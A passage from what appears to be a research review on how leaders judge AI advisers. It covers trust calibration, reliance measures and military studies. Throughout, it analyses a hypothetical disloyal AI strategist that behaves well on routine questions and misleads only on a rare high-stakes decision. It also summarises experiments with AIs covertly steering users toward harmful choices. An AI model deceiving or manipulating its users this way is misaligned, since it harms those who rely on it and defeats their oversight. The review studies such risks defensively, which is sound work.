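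In either case, the preference did not last once participants imagined giving the advisers work to do. They could now also choose no adviser, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The most informative comparison is between the 12% and 38% figures, because they cover the same six tasks, while the drafting tasks were different. Participants refused to let an adviser act about as often when the task affected other people, such as screening job applicants (40%), as when it was personal (37%). Participants with the most clear-cut values were more likely to refuse even a consultation (17%, against 5% of those with the least clear-cut values).

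So many people who would take an AI's advice would not let it act for them. A leader with the same reluctance would have some protection, but these participants never saw an adviser's advice succeed, so we can't tell whether ten successes would weaken that reluctance. The distinction between advising and acting may also fail to protect her when she most needs it. If she can't check the eleventh recommendation before dawn and follows it anyway, the strategist has in effect moved the brigades, even though it formally only gave advice.

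### Whether people notice a hidden aim

A leader could still be safe if she would notice an adviser working against her. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each, about either purchases or emotional difficulties. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI and rated them again. The AI either tried to help the participant, secretly tried to steer them toward a harmful option, or did the latter with a set of psychological tactics to draw on.

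| Decision and AI | Moved to a harmful option | Called the AI helpful | Mentioned a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, neutral AI | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchases, hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchases, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral AI | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

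(For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral AI and 62.3% for the AI with only a hidden aim, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

The AIs with hidden aims did a good deal of harm, and at least three quarters of the people who dealt with them still called them helpful. The tactics made people more suspicious about purchases but did not change how many ended up with a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about hidden motives, so the last column counts only people who brought them up unprompted, and others may have had unspoken doubts. "Helpful" could also describe either an adviser's skill or its goodwill. But if a leader's office asks her whether she finds the strategist helpful, it will learn little about whether the strategist is loyal.

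People can also see that something is wrong without knowing why. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students had an adviser that the researchers had instructed to mislead them, and it was wrong on all of the first four questions. These students rated honest mistakes (5.7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations. The researchers conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

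That may be a little harsh. Many of the questions were ones that people commonly get wrong, so an honest adviser with ordinary misconceptions could easily have failed all four, and some doubt about deception was reasonable. The case for deception would be stronger if an honest adviser could only have been guessing. A guesser would get four such questions wrong one time in sixteen, while an adviser told to mislead would do so almost every time, so a student who was 10% sure of deception at the start should have been about 64% sure by the end.

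Many students then agreed with this adviser despite distrusting it, which is harder to defend. They rated it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but on the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, 61% still ended up agreeing with it. Similarly, in the third experiment, students who never learned the right answers still sensed that the adviser that was always wrong was more deceptive than the one that was always right. Yet the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them at least as often (48% against 38%, a difference that could be due to chance).

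Once people know about an AI's manipulation, they see it as less capable as well as less ethical. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), after an interface flagged an AI's manipulation, ratings of how ethical it was fell by 0.85 standard deviations and ratings of how capable it was fell by 0.52.

### How far the results apply to a leader

All of these encounters were short. The conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and Mao and colleagues' participants saw a single page. A leader who works with an AI strategist for months has more chances to notice if it deceives her, but also more time to grow attached to it. The experiments on groups described earlier suggest that time alone would not protect her.

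The stakes were also low. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions, and He and colleagues paid ten cents for a good prediction. People would probably check more carefully if they had more to lose. That would help the leader's staff with the first ten recommendations, but they don't have time to check the eleventh.

Most of the participants were students or people who take surveys online, but experienced leaders may be no harder to mislead. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start but were no better at resisting the adviser. Those who enjoy thinking hard resisted it somewhat better.

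Much of the evidence on intentions also consists of ratings, and participants lose nothing if their ratings are wrong. The leader might rate her strategist's benevolence at a cautious 4 out of 7 and still order the brigades back at dawn because the strategist had been right ten times. Military officers have more practice than students at acting on advice they can't fully check, and a few researchers have tested how they respond when that advice comes from an AI.

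## How officers and political leaders judge AI advice

Armed forces now give their people a great deal of AI output to judge. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in one week, according to a September 2026 report (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It has about half a million heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*), and it now offers ChatGPT and Grok as well as Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). These figures don't show how many people ask the chatbots what to do and how many only want help with a memo.

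Military use of AI is most advanced in finding targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to identify targets. Using it, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. NATO has bought a version of the system. The US Air Force has experimented with software that drafts courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

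A few senior leaders have said publicly that they consult AI. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used it for a second opinion. Two months later, Major General William Taylor, then leading the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he was using a chatbot to help him make better decisions. Neither described an AI adviser like the leader's strategist. The best evidence on how such people might respond to AI advice comes from experiments with officers and cadets.

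### What raised and lowered officers' trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military draws its generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of something to measure how much each one matters. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology to fight an equally strong enemy. Each officer read nine descriptions of such a technology and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5.

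The descriptions varied in nine ways. Four were the platform (ground, air or space), the type of mission, the precision, and how much control humans kept. The other five were how many civilians died, how many soldiers the system saved, how much it contributed to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country used it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

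| Change in the described system | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with humans | −.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +.05 |

The platform made no reliable difference, and neither did the other country's identity, even when that country was China or Russia.

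These officers' trust in a system rose by only a fifth of a step when it contributed more to winning, but fell by more than a whole step when it killed many civilians. Once civilian deaths exceeded about twenty, officers trusted the system less however much it contributed to the mission. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

None of the nine features concerned the system's aims. "Purpose" meant the type of mission, such as strikes or intelligence collection. Regulation comes closest, because a regulator might discover that a maker had built a system to serve someone else, but an officer could equally value regulation as a safeguard against accidents or blame. Lushenko also defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. That definition covers ability but not benevolence, so his results can't show whether ability affects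 judgments of benevolence.

The survey's results also apply only loosely to advice. The article is about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read about a technology used on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers draw on similar considerations at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who doubts this could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. He also acknowledges that the survey didn't recreate the stress of a crisis. The officers read that a system contributed a lot to the mission, which is very different from watching it succeed ten times.

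### Cadets who seldom followed bad advice

Kahn and colleagues measured what people do with advice as well as what they say about it. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had ten seconds or less to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the cadets could keep their first answer or switch. The recommendations were wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

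In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept advice from a machine even when it is good. But that figure is probably a poor measure of distrust. Since the advice was correct in only about half the rounds, cadets must have been counted as rejecting it almost nine times out of ten when it was correct. They had identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, so many of these rejections were probably cadets keeping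 a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets paid attention to evidence of ability. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. This description made almost no difference to the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no reliable difference to the cadets.

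A questionnaire came closer to measuring views of AI's aims by asking whether people found AI "sinister". Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 6.9 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by 32.8 points. Cadets were still more worried than the public about AI's dangers and more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' caution is about how well AI works, not about malice. If so, their scepticism may offer little protection against mistaking competence for benevolence, because someone who doubts only a system's accuracy has less reason to hold back the longer it keeps being right.

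ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so some of the difference in their results may come from three more years of experience with AI, although the researchers argue that the task hadn't changed. The cadets were also in their early twenties, so they may not judge AI advice as generals would. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

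### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

Stronger evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the abstract in an August 2026 blog post, *AI for Military Support*, and the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* names the investigators.

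*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

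The result compares trust in AI with trust in people. It doesn't show that participants trusted the AI less than it deserved, and they could have been too willing to approve strikes recommended by either source. The effect of the extra detail suggests that participants were wary because they didn't know the basis for a recommendation. If they had suspected the system of serving someone else, its fuller account should have reassured them less. This is an inference, because the published summaries don't indicate that the researchers asked about the system's aims.

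Accounts of actual operations are harder to interpret. A passage from the paper, quoted in a comment on Schneier's post, discusses Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants. It cites reports that trust in the system grew until many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. They also point out that an army's procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Officers might then approve bad recommendations even if none of them personally trusted the algorithm too much.

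### Whether leaders will trust too much

These findings count against a simple prediction that military people will defer to AI. The war college officers put conditions on their trust, the cadets seldom followed wrong advice, and the Israeli personnel preferred human sources when many lives were at stake. Too little trust can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to them, the crew had overridden a combat system that correctly identified the plane as civilian.

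But none of these experiments let participants see an adviser succeed repeatedly. The cadets learned whether they were right only in the practice rounds, before they had received any advice. A track record could change their behaviour considerably. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when an automated aid had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy had varied. In the experiments described earlier, the students who gave in to an AI adviser with a perfect record fit the same pattern. So the officers' caution may be a better guide to how a leader would treat her strategist's first recommendation than to how she would treat its eleventh.

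A leader who trusts an adviser too little overall can still make the carry-over mistake. Suppose a sceptical general starts out 40% sure that an AI strategist is loyal and becomes 65% sure after ten successes that never tested its loyalty. A more trusting colleague is 70% sure throughout. The general still trusts the strategist less than his colleague does, but only the general has treated competence as evidence of loyalty. An experiment that compared only their final levels of trust would wrongly suggest that the colleague was the one who made the mistake.

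### Perry's test of character

Some officers have tried to judge an AI's character directly. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, proposes evaluating language models on character, competence and control, much as a commander evaluates junior lieutenants. Competence covers truthfulness, robustness and privacy. Control covers transparency and accountability, so that people can understand a recommendation, trace it to its sources and establish who is responsible for it.

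Perry, then a lieutenant colonel, defines character as the fit between a model's "intentions" and human values, though he acknowledges that a model has no character in the traditional sense. He divides it into machine ethics, fairness and safety, each with several measures weighted by their military importance. The character measure with the most weight (1.4) tests whether the model can identify wrong acts in a set of moral scenarios. Others test whether it produces stereotypes, resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, or refuses harmless requests. The results come from TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer systems have long since overtaken.

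These measures test how a model answers questions. A disloyal strategist that understood ethics would also say that harming civilians for propaganda is wrong, so a capable model's right answer may reflect only knowledge and is weak evidence of loyalty. A bad score is more informative, because a model that approves of harming civilians lacks either the knowledge or the values a commander needs. The test of resistance to misuse does put a model under pressure, but the pressure comes from a user who wants something harmful. None of the measures puts the model in a situation where its behavior would show whether it is loyal to the commander.

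Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be the measure most relevant to loyalty, because an adviser that flatters a leader into a bad decision isn't serving her interests. Perry counts resistance to sycophancy as part of competence and gives it a weight of 1.1, compared with 1.5 for factual knowledge.

Control could reveal more about a model's aims than either of the other two parts. If a leader could trace the eleventh recommendation to the reports behind it, she might find that the strategist had ignored everything that favoured leaving the brigades where they were. But the benchmark didn't measure control. Perry proposes two measures, one for transparency and one for traceability, and until someone develops them, he recommends judging these qualities through simulations, interviews and adversarial tests. He also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect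 how it reached its answer.

The framework usefully scores character separately. Perry finds that some models were strong on facts and weak on ethics or fairness. A commander who saw only a model's good record would miss that weakness. But the models that did best on the most heavily weighted measures also tended to do well on the rest. This may only show that capable models are better at tests, including tests of ethics, but a reader could take it as evidence that they have better intentions.

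Perry wavers about how much performance should count. He warns officers against treating language models as teammates with human instincts, yet he also asks why an officer shouldn't trust a model that has proved itself, just as a pilot trusts a reliable autopilot. Reliability is nearly all a pilot needs to know about an autopilot, but an officer needs to know more about a strategist, and a good character score from this benchmark would not provide that information.

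### How high command could strengthen or weaken carry-over

None of this research measured carry-over in military commanders or political leaders. Any account of how their working conditions affect it is therefore inference, although researchers have measured some of the factors involved.

Leaders see few outcomes, and those are hard to interpret. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* notes that military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data sparse. Suppose luck matters so much that a highly skilled strategist succeeds 65% of the time and an average one 60%. Ten successes in a row should then raise a leader's confidence that an AI strategist is highly skilled from 50% to only about 69%, compared with 98% in the earlier example. If she judged the record correctly, she would be less confident in the AI's skill, and so have less confidence to carry over to its benevolence. But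 outcome bias leads people to give credit for luck, so noisy results may protect her from that mistake much less than they should.

An AI system can also build a long track record quickly. Shereshevsky illustrates the speed of these systems with a hypothetical in which human analysts find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds fifty in a day. A commander using such a system could see more than a thousand recommendations in a month. That number would be impressive, but routine successes would still add little evidence that the system was loyal.

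Leaders share the credit for success with their advisers, which could either weaken or strengthen their trust in an adviser's motives. A head of government who believes that her own nerve won the dispute will give the strategist less credit, and so have less reason to assume it means well. But she may also come to think of it as a partner in her victory. Blame is likely to make misplaced trust worse. Lushenko expects that leaders who follow a machine's advice into a failed war could face censure or removal from office. Once she has publicly backed the strategist, evidence that it serves someone else would also be evidence against her own judgment, so she would have a reason to explain that evidence away.

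Time pressure probably strengthens carry-over. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues, without measuring the effect, that people have less room to deliberate when AI makes recommendations faster than they can question them. In the laboratory study of the nervous woman, distracted observers made less allowance for other explanations of her behaviour. The cadets, however, had only seconds to identify each aircraft and still resisted most of the wrong advice. They could check wings and tails against a guide, but a leader has no such guide to her strategist's motives.

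A leader's staff may make an AI strategist look more reliable than it is by stopping bad recommendations before she sees them. Suppose 70 of every 100 recommendations are good, and her staff pass all of these but stop 20 of the 30 bad ones. She then sees 80 recommendations, about 88% of them good, and a run of ten good ones is about nine times as likely as it would be without the filtering. If she forgets about the filtering, she will credit the strategist with her staff's work and expect too much of an eleventh recommendation that they have no time to check. Her staff have seen the rejected recommendations, so they should judge the strategist more accurately. But Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they see others using it, and that military leaders shape what their subordinates adopt. Officers who think the leader favours the strategist may keep their doubts to themselves,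 and she may take their silence for agreement.

Of these conditions, researchers have measured only professional scepticism in military people, and it seems to reduce reliance on bad advice. Whether it also weakens carry-over depends on whether the sceptic doubts the adviser's loyalty or only its accuracy. An intelligence officer who has handled double agents might ask whom any source really serves. West Point aims to give its cadets "justified confidence" in AI, which Kahn and colleagues explain as expecting a system to be as accurate as it is. A cadet could meet that standard without asking whom the system serves.

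## What trust calibration measures and what it leaves out

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions mostly use a standard like West Point's, in which people should trust a system as much as its performance merits. They call this match trust calibration, and they can measure it well when questions have known answers. Such a test compares a leader's trust in her AI strategist with how often the strategist is right. Her trust could pass and still be misplaced, because a strategist can be right very often while serving someone else.

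### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Trust that exceeds a machine's capability is overtrust, and it leads to misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability is distrust, and it leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. "Distrust" in this sense doesn't imply suspicion about motives.

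Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the strategist is right 95% of the time about supplies and 55% of the time about what the neighbouring state will do next. If the leader expects 77% and 73%, her trust is correct on average but has poor resolution, because it differs by only 4 points when the strategist's accuracy differs by 40.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or moment. With high functional specificity, she could trust the strategist's supply estimates more or less than its political forecasts. With high temporal specificity, if jamming cut off its satellite images for an hour, her trust would fall for that hour and then recover.

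People who are generally ready to trust machines do not necessarily overtrust them. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

All of these concepts compare trust with the machine's capability. Lee and See list purpose among the grounds of trust, but in the diagram that defines overtrust and distrust, they label one axis "Automation capability (trustworthiness)", as if capability and trustworthiness were the same. The two are nearly the same for a paper mill's controller, since it has no rival aim and its faults appear as poor performance.

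Temporal specificity could in principle fit aims into this scheme. A strategist that misleads the leader only when the stakes are high would count as less capable at those moments, and she should trust it less then. To do so, she would have to know which moments they were, and she couldn't learn that from its past performance. An unskilled adviser also tends to go wrong on hard questions, while a disloyal one goes wrong where misleading serves its aims, even if the question is easy.

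### How researchers count errors of reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers often measure reliance instead. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) uses a common design in which people answer a question, see an AI's advice and then answer again. Only cases where the first answer differed from the advice count, because otherwise the person had no decision to make. Switching to wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

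Suppose an operations officer on the leader's staff tries out the strategist on 100 yes-or-no questions about past crises, and its answer differs from his on every one. It is right on 80 and he is right on the other 20. He switches to its answer on 72 of the 80 questions it got right and on 8 of the 20 it got wrong.

- His under-reliance rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%.
- His over-reliance rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

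He has followed the strategist 80 times out of 100 and, if asked, would say it is right 80% of the time. His overall trust is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though he made 16 mistakes. His final score is 84, from 72 correct switches and 12 correct refusals.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses two problems: following an AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it on the wrong occasions. To separate them, they start from the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person's score with two others.

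The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever party is better on average, which here is the strategist, with 80. The rational benchmark is the best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the available information. Suppose a perfectly rational officer could sort the advice into 80 answers that look sound, of which 78 are right, and 20 that look doubtful, of which 18 are wrong. He would score 96 by following the first group and rejecting the second.

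The real officer gains 4 of the 16 points available above the baseline. He follows the strategist 80 times, as the rational officer does, so he loses nothing by relying on it too much or too little, and advice to trust it less would not help him. All 12 missing points are what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the AI's answer is better than one's own.

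They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't significantly reduce either loss. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done best by following it every time.

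### The same scores from a disloyal strategist

Suppose the officer tests a second strategist that has the same skill and gives the same 100 answers, but serves its maker. It would mislead the leader only on a rare decision that mattered greatly to its maker, such as whether to pull two brigades back from the border. None of the 100 questions involves such a decision.

The officer's error rates are still 10% and 40%, and his score is still 84, between a baseline of 80 and a benchmark of 96. His estimate of the strategist's accuracy on such questions is still correct. These figures depend only on the questions, the right answers, the information he had, the advice and his choices, none of which has changed. A user can therefore be perfectly calibrated to an adviser's accuracy and wrong about its intentions. Even an officer who accepted all 80 right answers and rejected all 20 wrong ones could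 be wrong about the strategist's intentions.

A somewhat larger sample might not help. If a decision that tempts the strategist to mislead comes up once in a thousand recommendations, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. If one did come up, the strategist's accuracy might fall from 80% to 79%, and the misleading answer would count the same as a bad fuel estimate. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, so their method could give a disastrous answer its proper weight. But they estimate the benchmark from the cases in the experiment, so a case that never came up has no weight.

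The leader would do even better than the officer on a measure from *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025). They define a team's distance from perfect calibration as the reward it could have received by following the best opinion every time, minus the reward it did receive. The leader followed ten recommendations, and all of them turned out well. If nothing better was available, her distance is zero when she reaches the eleventh.

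Henrique and Santos acknowledge that their measure covers only past decisions. They also built an algorithm that learns from past rewards which opinions to follow, and it increased rewards by 10% to 38% on three existing datasets. The algorithm judges individual opinions rather than the adviser's trustworthiness, and it wouldn't learn from the leader's ten successes to flag the eleventh recommendation.

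### Whether trust has the right cause

A stricter standard than calibration depends on where the trust comes from. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that anyone who discusses trust in an AI should state the "contract", meaning what the user trusts the AI to do. The AI is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can do what the contract specifies. A user's trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes it.

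A user may trust a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right about the model. The trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. In the experiments reported in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, longer explanations similarly made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

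This definition suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system really is, for example by handicapping it, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of that trust is warranted.

To apply the test to aims, researchers would need two equally skilled versions of an adviser, one loyal and one disloyal. The contract would be benevolence, as defined earlier. Jacovi and colleagues hold that an AI has no real intent, but the test doesn't require intent, since the two versions need only differ in the advice they would give. Because a disloyal adviser is still capable of giving good advice, their definition of trustworthiness would have to change to depend on whether the adviser would actually give it.

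Sabour and colleagues nearly ran this test by giving some participants an AI with a hidden aim. The hidden aim lowered the share of people who called the AI helpful by about 11 percentage points for purchases and by less than one point for emotional decisions. If calling the AI helpful reflects trust in its goodwill at all, very little of that trust was warranted.

That AI was already acting on its hidden aim. If a disloyal strategist behaves well for now, no experiment is needed to know the test's result. People see the same advice from the loyal and disloyal versions, so they will trust both equally unless they know something else about them. Any trust in the strategist's intentions that rests on such advice is unwarranted, even if the strategist happens to be loyal. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for this, noting that appropriate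 trust need not be warranted.

The leader's ten successes can still justify raising her confidence from 70% to 78%, because they ruled out a clumsy disloyal strategist. If she is now 95% sure, they don't justify the rest of the increase.

Jacovi and colleagues accept a track record as a source of warranted trust, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. But they require the cases in the record to match those in which the user will later need to trust the system. Ten low-stakes recommendations don't match an eleventh that exposes the border.

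### What interventions achieve for accuracy

Calibration is hard to improve even when the right answers are known. Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied advice, and the researchers arranged for half of its advice on the logic questions to be wrong. Some participants saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. The results below are for the logic questions.

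| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but also seemed to make them reject right advice more often, though that increase could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good reliance to bad, from 1.17 to 1.62. In the task with the jars, none of the three significantly improved it. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every time.

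Across all the groups, the AI's advice raised accuracy on the logic questions from 36% to 46%. Accuracy would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. People's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a newer experiment that varied how finely an AI showed its uncertainty. The 192 participants each got eight hard medical questions with AI answers, four of which were wrong. Depending on their group, they saw no uncertainty information, one number for the whole answer, a number for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

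The shading was meant to encourage caution, but it raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw a figure for each step were less sure of their own answers, yet they searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who were shown no uncertainty information. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

Some earlier experiments had more encouraging results. In *I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024), people agreed with a system less often when it expressed doubt in the first person. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), people found answers easier to check when colours showed how factual each phrase was likely to be, though they also trusted those answers more.

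All of these interventions address accuracy, and some of them depend on the AI's honesty. Villavicencio and colleagues got the confidence figures for whole answers and for steps by asking the model how sure it was, and a disloyal strategist could report that it was very sure. The shading came from the probabilities the model gave to its words, which would be harder to fake. But these probabilities measure how sure a model is of its wording, and a strategist set on misleading the leader might have no doubt about what to write. The display could then reassure her when she most needs a warning.

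A disclaimer doesn't have this weakness, because a reminder to check advice is useful whether the adviser is mistaken or disloyal. But it helps only people who have time to check, and the leader has to decide before dawn.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that calibration is the right goal for many decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes the path, which has no trees for shelter, then slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to believe the AI about the distance, but we can't judge from that whether taking the path was a good decision.

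According to Benk and Sokol, calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which people know the options and what might follow from each. It requires that someone can say which advice was correct. It also requires a stable standard, but an AI may change its user's beliefs and goals as they work together. The user must also have already settled the goals and options, and settling them is often the hardest part.

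They object that researchers have carried the idea from industrial automation to medicine, policing and investment without checking that these assumptions still hold. Their most recent example is a 2026 paper by Ojewale and colleagues, *More is not better*, which applies the idea to language models that help with personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions. That paper is about visual uncertainty cues, and its subtitle refers to "the fragility of trust calibration", which also describes the results from Bo and Villavicencio.

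Strategic advice often breaks all three assumptions. If the neighbouring state stood down after the leader's tenth decision, she can't know whether it would have done so anyway, so even her count of successes is uncertain. Over months of conversation, the strategist might change how much she is willing to give up for peace, and so what counts as good advice. An adviser can also mislead her through the options it offers. It might compare three ways to punish the neighbour and correctly identify the best one, but never mention talks. The honest liaison officer from the allied government could serve his own side this way without lying.

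Benk and Sokol want people and AI systems to work out goals, options and strategies together, instead of having people only accept or reject a recommendation. This might reveal a missing option, which measuring accuracy would never do. But it would also give the AI more influence over what people want, so its loyalty would matter even more.

Benk and Sokol argue that the formal model by Guo and colleagues assumes known payoffs and an optimal benchmark, so it works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. This is their answer to the claim that calibration only needs a better formal model like this one.

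A formal model of the strategist's intentions is more useful than that answer suggests. Let *p* be the probability that the strategist is loyal. Suppose a loyal strategist would be right about the border 80% of the time and a disloyal one would always mislead. The chance that the eleventh recommendation is sound is then 0.8 × *p*. If the leader is 70% sure of the strategist's loyalty, that chance is 56%, but someone who considered only its accuracy would expect 80%. If sound advice would help her as much as bad advice would hurt her, she should follow the recommendation only if *p* is above 62.5%.

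The model shows that she needs to know *p*, but she can't learn it from the model or from the strategist's accuracy on ordinary questions. So Benk and Sokol are right that a calibration score can't settle the border decision. Their objection is much weaker for the many small-world questions a military staff might ask, such as how long a convoy will take or whether an aircraft is hostile. Calibrating trust to accuracy is a sensible goal for those questions, and a staff that measured this calibration would learn when to overrule the strategist on them.

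## Ways to keep judgments of skill and of intentions apart

Staff who know how far to trust an AI strategist's accuracy still have to judge whose ends it serves. Researchers have tested several methods that might keep people from basing that judgment on a run of successes. Most of the tests involved people judging other people, and none measured whether seeing an AI's skill leads people to think it loyal, so applying the results to an AI strategist takes some inference.

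### Recalling conduct before rating it

One could ask the leader to rate her strategist's ability, benevolence and integrity on separate scales, but this probably achieves little by itself. The workplace studies that Colquitt, Scott and LePine pooled used separate scales, and the three ratings were still strongly correlated. If the leader has already formed an overall impression of her strategist, she will base all three ratings on it.

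Structured recall is meant to act before that impression takes over. Raters recall specific good and bad things a person did, then give their ratings. Baltes and Parker (2000), in *Reducing the Effects of Performance Expectations on Behavioral Ratings*, applied the method to the performance-cue effect described earlier.

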